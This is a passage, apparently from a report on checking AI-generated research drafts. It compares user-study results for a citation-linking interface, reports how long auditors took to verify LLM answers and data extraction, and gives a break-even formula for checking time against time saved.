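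| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

PaperTrail made participants more wary of the model, but they did not edit its text more. People who trusted the model more changed less of the draft when they used the simpler interface (a correlation of 0.57), but not when they used PaperTrail (0.06).

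More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail also took about 90 seconds to process a new question, and some participants found the screen cluttered.

Detailed links may still be useful despite these results. The reliance score counts changed words, not corrected errors, so someone who checked every claim and found the draft accurate would get the same score as someone who never read it. The simpler interface also had links to exact passages, which many commercial products lack. However, the sample probably makes people look more diligent than they are, because the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some for rushing through the tasks without using the interface.

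### Whether checking uses up the time saved

If researchers skip checks because they are short of time, how long a check takes matters as much as the design of the links. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it took to check AI answers to background questions, such as how a disease progresses without treatment. The study used one question from each of 25 reviews for US health agencies. The check took 10 to 30 minutes for the 20 published reviews, though the detailed results give up to 40 minutes for one of them. It took 15 to 60 minutes for the five unpublished reviews, each of which had answers from two models.

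The models dated from 2023 and most gave no references, so the two raters had to find the evidence themselves. The slowest check took 50 to 60 minutes, for an answer about migraine with three citations that even a research librarian could not trace. The raters found few errors overall, but at first they agreed on the number of factual errors in only 80% of answers. A second auditor is therefore worth having for the most important claims, although this doubles the work. Hempel and colleagues did not measure how long people would have needed to write the answers, so the checking times alone are not enough to tell whether AI saved any work.

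A simple formula gives the point at which checking uses up all the time saved:

break-even minutes per claim = hours saved × 60 ÷ claims checked

If AI saves 40 hours on a report and the auditor checks all 200 claims, the break-even point is 12 minutes per claim. At 20 minutes per claim, checking takes 67 hours, which is more time than the AI saved. At two minutes, which may be realistic when the exact passage appears next to the claim, it takes about seven hours. If the auditor checks only 60 claims at 20 minutes each, checking takes 20 hours, half of the time saved.

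Experiments on data extraction suggest that checking a draft is usually faster than starting from nothing. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, AI extraction took less than 14 minutes per study including human review, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers needed 83 seconds per item when they started from the AI's values and 114 seconds without them. They said the AI's values helped them find the right place in the paper. Accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85, so about one item in seven was still wrong after an expert had checked it. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a small randomized trial, AI was faster by 27.5 to 34.5 minutes, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.099).

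For a whole review, the saving is less certain. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared two reviews of the same economic question, each done by one junior researcher in early 2024. The review done with AI tools took 90.5 hours and the other took 117.75. Analysing papers took 15 hours with AI instead of 34, but revisions took 27 hours instead of 18.25 because the first draft was weaker. With only one researcher per review, the difference in total time could reflect how fast each of them worked. The two reviews also had only four studies in common, out of 20 in one and 22 in the other.

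On this evidence, checking reduces the time saved but does not usually cancel it, at least for data extraction. None of these experiments compared audit times for the same report with good and poor links, so the benefit of the links is still an estimate. That benefit also applies to only part of the work. In the audit of drug X, exact quotations would have sped up the checks on claims 1, 2 and 8, but finding trial C would have taken just as long.
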